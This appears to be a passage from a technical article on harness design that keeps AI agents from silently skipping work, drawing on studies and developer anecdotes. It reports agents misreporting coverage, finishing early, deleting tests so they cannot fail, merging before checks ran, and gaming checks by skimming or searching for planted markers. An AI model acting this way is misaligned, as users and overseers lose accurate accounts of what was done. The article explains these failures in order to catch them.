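A narrower question is easier for the model to judge. Smyth and colleagues computed coverage with a program, then gave a model the list of unread files and the agent's report and asked whether the report disclosed the gap. They repeated the judgement eight times for each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight answers matched in 91.1% of those runs. The judge was therefore consistent, though it could be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report had claimed full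 coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

### Subagents that have stopped

Smyth and colleagues received no review from eight of the 200 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some ended with a message that work was still under way, and three ended early without the review that the agent had delegated. The researchers reran all eight, and each rerun delivered a review. A missing report is easy to notice, but it is harder to tell that one of seven subagents has stopped when the main agent writes its report from the other six. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic says Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

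The harness can record when each subagent started, when it last used a tool and how it ended. If a subagent hasn't used a tool for, say, ten minutes, the harness can restart it or return its items to the list. It should also hold back the final report until every subagent has ended and accounted for the items it received.

Checking that a subagent is still running catches crashes, lapsed timers and subagents that ended early. It misses a subagent that is running but doing the wrong thing, like the watcher in Anthropic's logs that was querying the wrong interface. To catch that, the harness has to check for results, such as newly completed items.

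These checks take almost no compute in ordinary code. If the main agent does them itself, rereading 100,000 tokens of history each time, 20 checks would use 2 million tokens before caching.

### Blocked and duplicate items

Some skips are legitimate, and a check that treats them as failures will push agents to hide them or do pointless work. The team can allow a few reasons and define the evidence for each:

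| Status | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | Its checksum matches that of a file the agent read in full |
| Blocked | The trace contains the attempt and the resulting error |
| Out of scope | The user approved the exclusion |

An agent's stated reason for skipping a file isn't enough on its own, because the agent could call a long file a duplicate or call a difficult one blocked without trying it.

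Skipped items should stay in the total when a team calculates coverage. Suppose an agent reads 70 of 80 files, and of the other ten, five are proven duplicates, three are blocked and two have no explanation. Coverage is 87.5%, and the team can account for 97.5% of the files. The team can ignore the duplicates, but someone still has to get access to the three blocked files, and an agent has to read the two unexplained ones.

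### One item per run

Finding a skip after the run means doing part of the job twice. A team can prevent some skips by using ordinary code to loop through the items and start a separate run for each one, so that moving to the next item never depends on the model.

Tag1's *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In* describes an agent whose work got worse partway through a task. Tag1 sells web engineering services, and the article promotes the company's use of AI. One of its engineers, Scott Hadfield, asked Claude Code to find a website's add-on modules and run a security audit on each. The first few audits were good, but then the agent began guessing what modules did. After 18 of the 25 modules, it said that six were left, although seven remained, and that it would batch them into one audit, which turned out poor.

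Hadfield first suspected that the product was limiting heavy work on flat-rate subscriptions. He then decided that the agent's goal of finishing the list conflicted with auditing each module properly. He replaced the agent that managed the list with a short script that starts a separate audit for each module. According to Tag1, auditing one module at a time gave far more comprehensive results.

The article gives no counts, and its explanation is only a guess. The script removed the competing goal, but it also gave each audit an empty context window, so overload or context anxiety would explain the result equally well. A team can use the method without knowing which explanation is right. The script guarantees that every module gets an audit, although the agent could still skimp on any of them.

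Splitting the job can even save tokens, because the agent no longer rereads the earlier files. With the same figures as before (a prompt of 10,000 tokens that grows by 2,000 with each pass), an agent reads about 7.3 million tokens if it opens 80 files in one run and then reports. Eighty separate runs of two passes each read 1.76 million in total, though caching narrows the difference.

The main drawback is that some flaws are visible only when files are read together, such as when code in one file relies on a check that another file doesn't make. A team can group related files or add a final run that looks at the findings together. Tag1 recommends letting the model choose the next steps when nobody knows them in advance, as in open-ended research.

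#### Evidence from controlled experiments

The best evidence for splitting work comes from an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, which required six models to use subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. On average, agents with subagents read 87.3% of the lines, compared with 67.0% for agents working alone, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9%.

When agents still left a review incomplete, they hid or denied the gap more often, in 93.8% of cases compared with 80.7% before. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so the number of misleading reviews also fell, from about 276 to 183. Splitting the work therefore reduced silent skipping overall, mainly because agents skipped less.

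Shin's results seem to contradict those of Smyth and colleagues, but Shin measured whether the model used the method the user had asked for, while Smyth and colleagues measured how much text reached any of the agents. In Shin's tests, models that had tools to delegate never followed the instruction to open files one at a time, and compliance rose to about 75% when Shin removed those tools. Subagents can improve coverage while breaking an instruction about method, so a team should decide whether it needs coverage or compliance with the method.

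### Keeping the list across sessions

Software projects are harder to divide than a folder of files because each feature builds on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a method for projects that span many sessions. Without it, agents tended to attempt the whole program at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes look at what earlier sessions had built and declare the job done.

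In Anthropic's harness, the first session expands the user's request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. Each later session works on one feature and leaves notes for the next. A new session therefore finds a long list of failing features as well as a partly working program.

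According to Seven Mental, a site that summarises the article, agents may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and only after testing the feature in the running program. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because models are less likely to rewrite it casually. But the agent that built the feature still records the result.

Anthropic addressed that weakness in a 2026 follow-up by adding a second agent as evaluator. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what "done" would mean. For one stage of building a program for making video games, they set 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the program as a person would, and the stage failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

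At first the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real problems, it dismissed them and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable, and it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. In a later project, a music program, it caught a recording button that switched on and off without recording any sound. The builder could easily have marked that button as passing on a feature list it filled in itself.

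The game made by a single agent didn't respond to the player, while the one from the full harness worked. The harness cost over 20 times as much. This is one comparison by the company that sells the model. The harness also expanded the request into a much larger program, so the evaluator alone doesn't account for the improvement or the extra cost.

Some of these precautions become unnecessary as models improve. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check only at the end. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date. A team can test these assumptions by removing one part of its harness at a time and comparing coverage.

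### A finishing condition outside the model

In *BABA-Bench*, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent called the "finish" tool while required work remained. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Almost all of the agents that finished early had done some of the work.

When the agent tries to end the run, the harness can use a program to check the list. If any item lacks its evidence, the harness sends the agent the names of those items and continues the run. This is more reliable than Vanik's stop hook, which searched the closing message for suspicious phrases, because an agent can't pass by choosing different words.

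Putting the stopping condition only in the prompt is weaker. Greenblatt saw models confirm that a stopping condition was unmet and stop anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied the reverse problem in mostly small models, which kept searching a source they had judged useless. Telling them the rule or the cost changed when they stopped, but they still didn't base that decision on the evidence. With twice the budget, they typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and were no more successful.

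Some evidence suggests that an outside check discourages false reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false reports of success made up 45% and 48% of failures in two kinds of customer service where only the agent could change the system. They made up 3% in a third kind, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The paper treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the third kind also differed in other ways.

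A finishing condition needs a limit on retries, or one impossible item could keep the run going indefinitely. *BABA-Bench* attributes most unfinished cases to agents that couldn't find a way to reach the outcome, and more turns may not help them. After a few failed attempts, the harness should mark the item as unfinished and pass it to a person.

### A required list of work not done

The final report should have a section for unfinished items, which must be filled in even if the answer is "none". A program should fill it in from the trace and leave the agent to add reasons, because asking the agent to report gaps is not enough. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent how it had scoped its review, and most of the incomplete reviews still didn't disclose the gap.

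Fixed terms such as "read in full", "searched" and "not opened" also help, because agents often choose verbs that are hard to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. Claude Opus 5 wrote a much better report on the same task. It said it had read 74 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap, so a user could act on the report at once.

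The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping a log of its work. Shin found that models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time but never followed the instructions for reading files. A team that requires a log will probably get one, whether or not the agent read the files.

### How an agent can pass a check without doing the work

Every check measures something slightly different from the work itself. An agent can print all 80 files with one command and pay attention to only a few, and the program will still record full coverage because every line reached the model. It can mark a feature as passing without running it. If each file contains a planted marker, it can search for the markers instead of reading the files.

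Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes two silent skips in his own project. He had told the agent to write tests for every new behaviour. It wrote 154, but none covered the program's main purpose. It also set up automatic checks, then merged its changes before the checks had started. The project's rules blocked a merge only if a check was failing or still running, so they let this one through. A safer rule would require specific named checks to have run and passed before any merge.

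An agent can also remove the check. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), the agent concluded that tests can't fail if they don't exist. The developer added a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that reduced test coverage is the only thing worse than a failing test, and reports that the problem never came back.

Other developers have found written rules less effective. *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, named after Claude Code's file of standing instructions, describes a model that broke a rule and then quoted it word for word when challenged. Its author uses three AI reviewers and still finds violations every week. Both accounts are anecdotes, but the second suggests that a team should enforce important rules in code. For example, a program can count the tests before and after a run and reject the work if any have disappeared.

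The team should keep the item list, the tests and the coverage program outside the agent's reach. It should also use more than one kind of evidence, because an agent that prints every file to pass the coverage check may still miss a planted error, and one that searches for planted errors will leave most lines unread.
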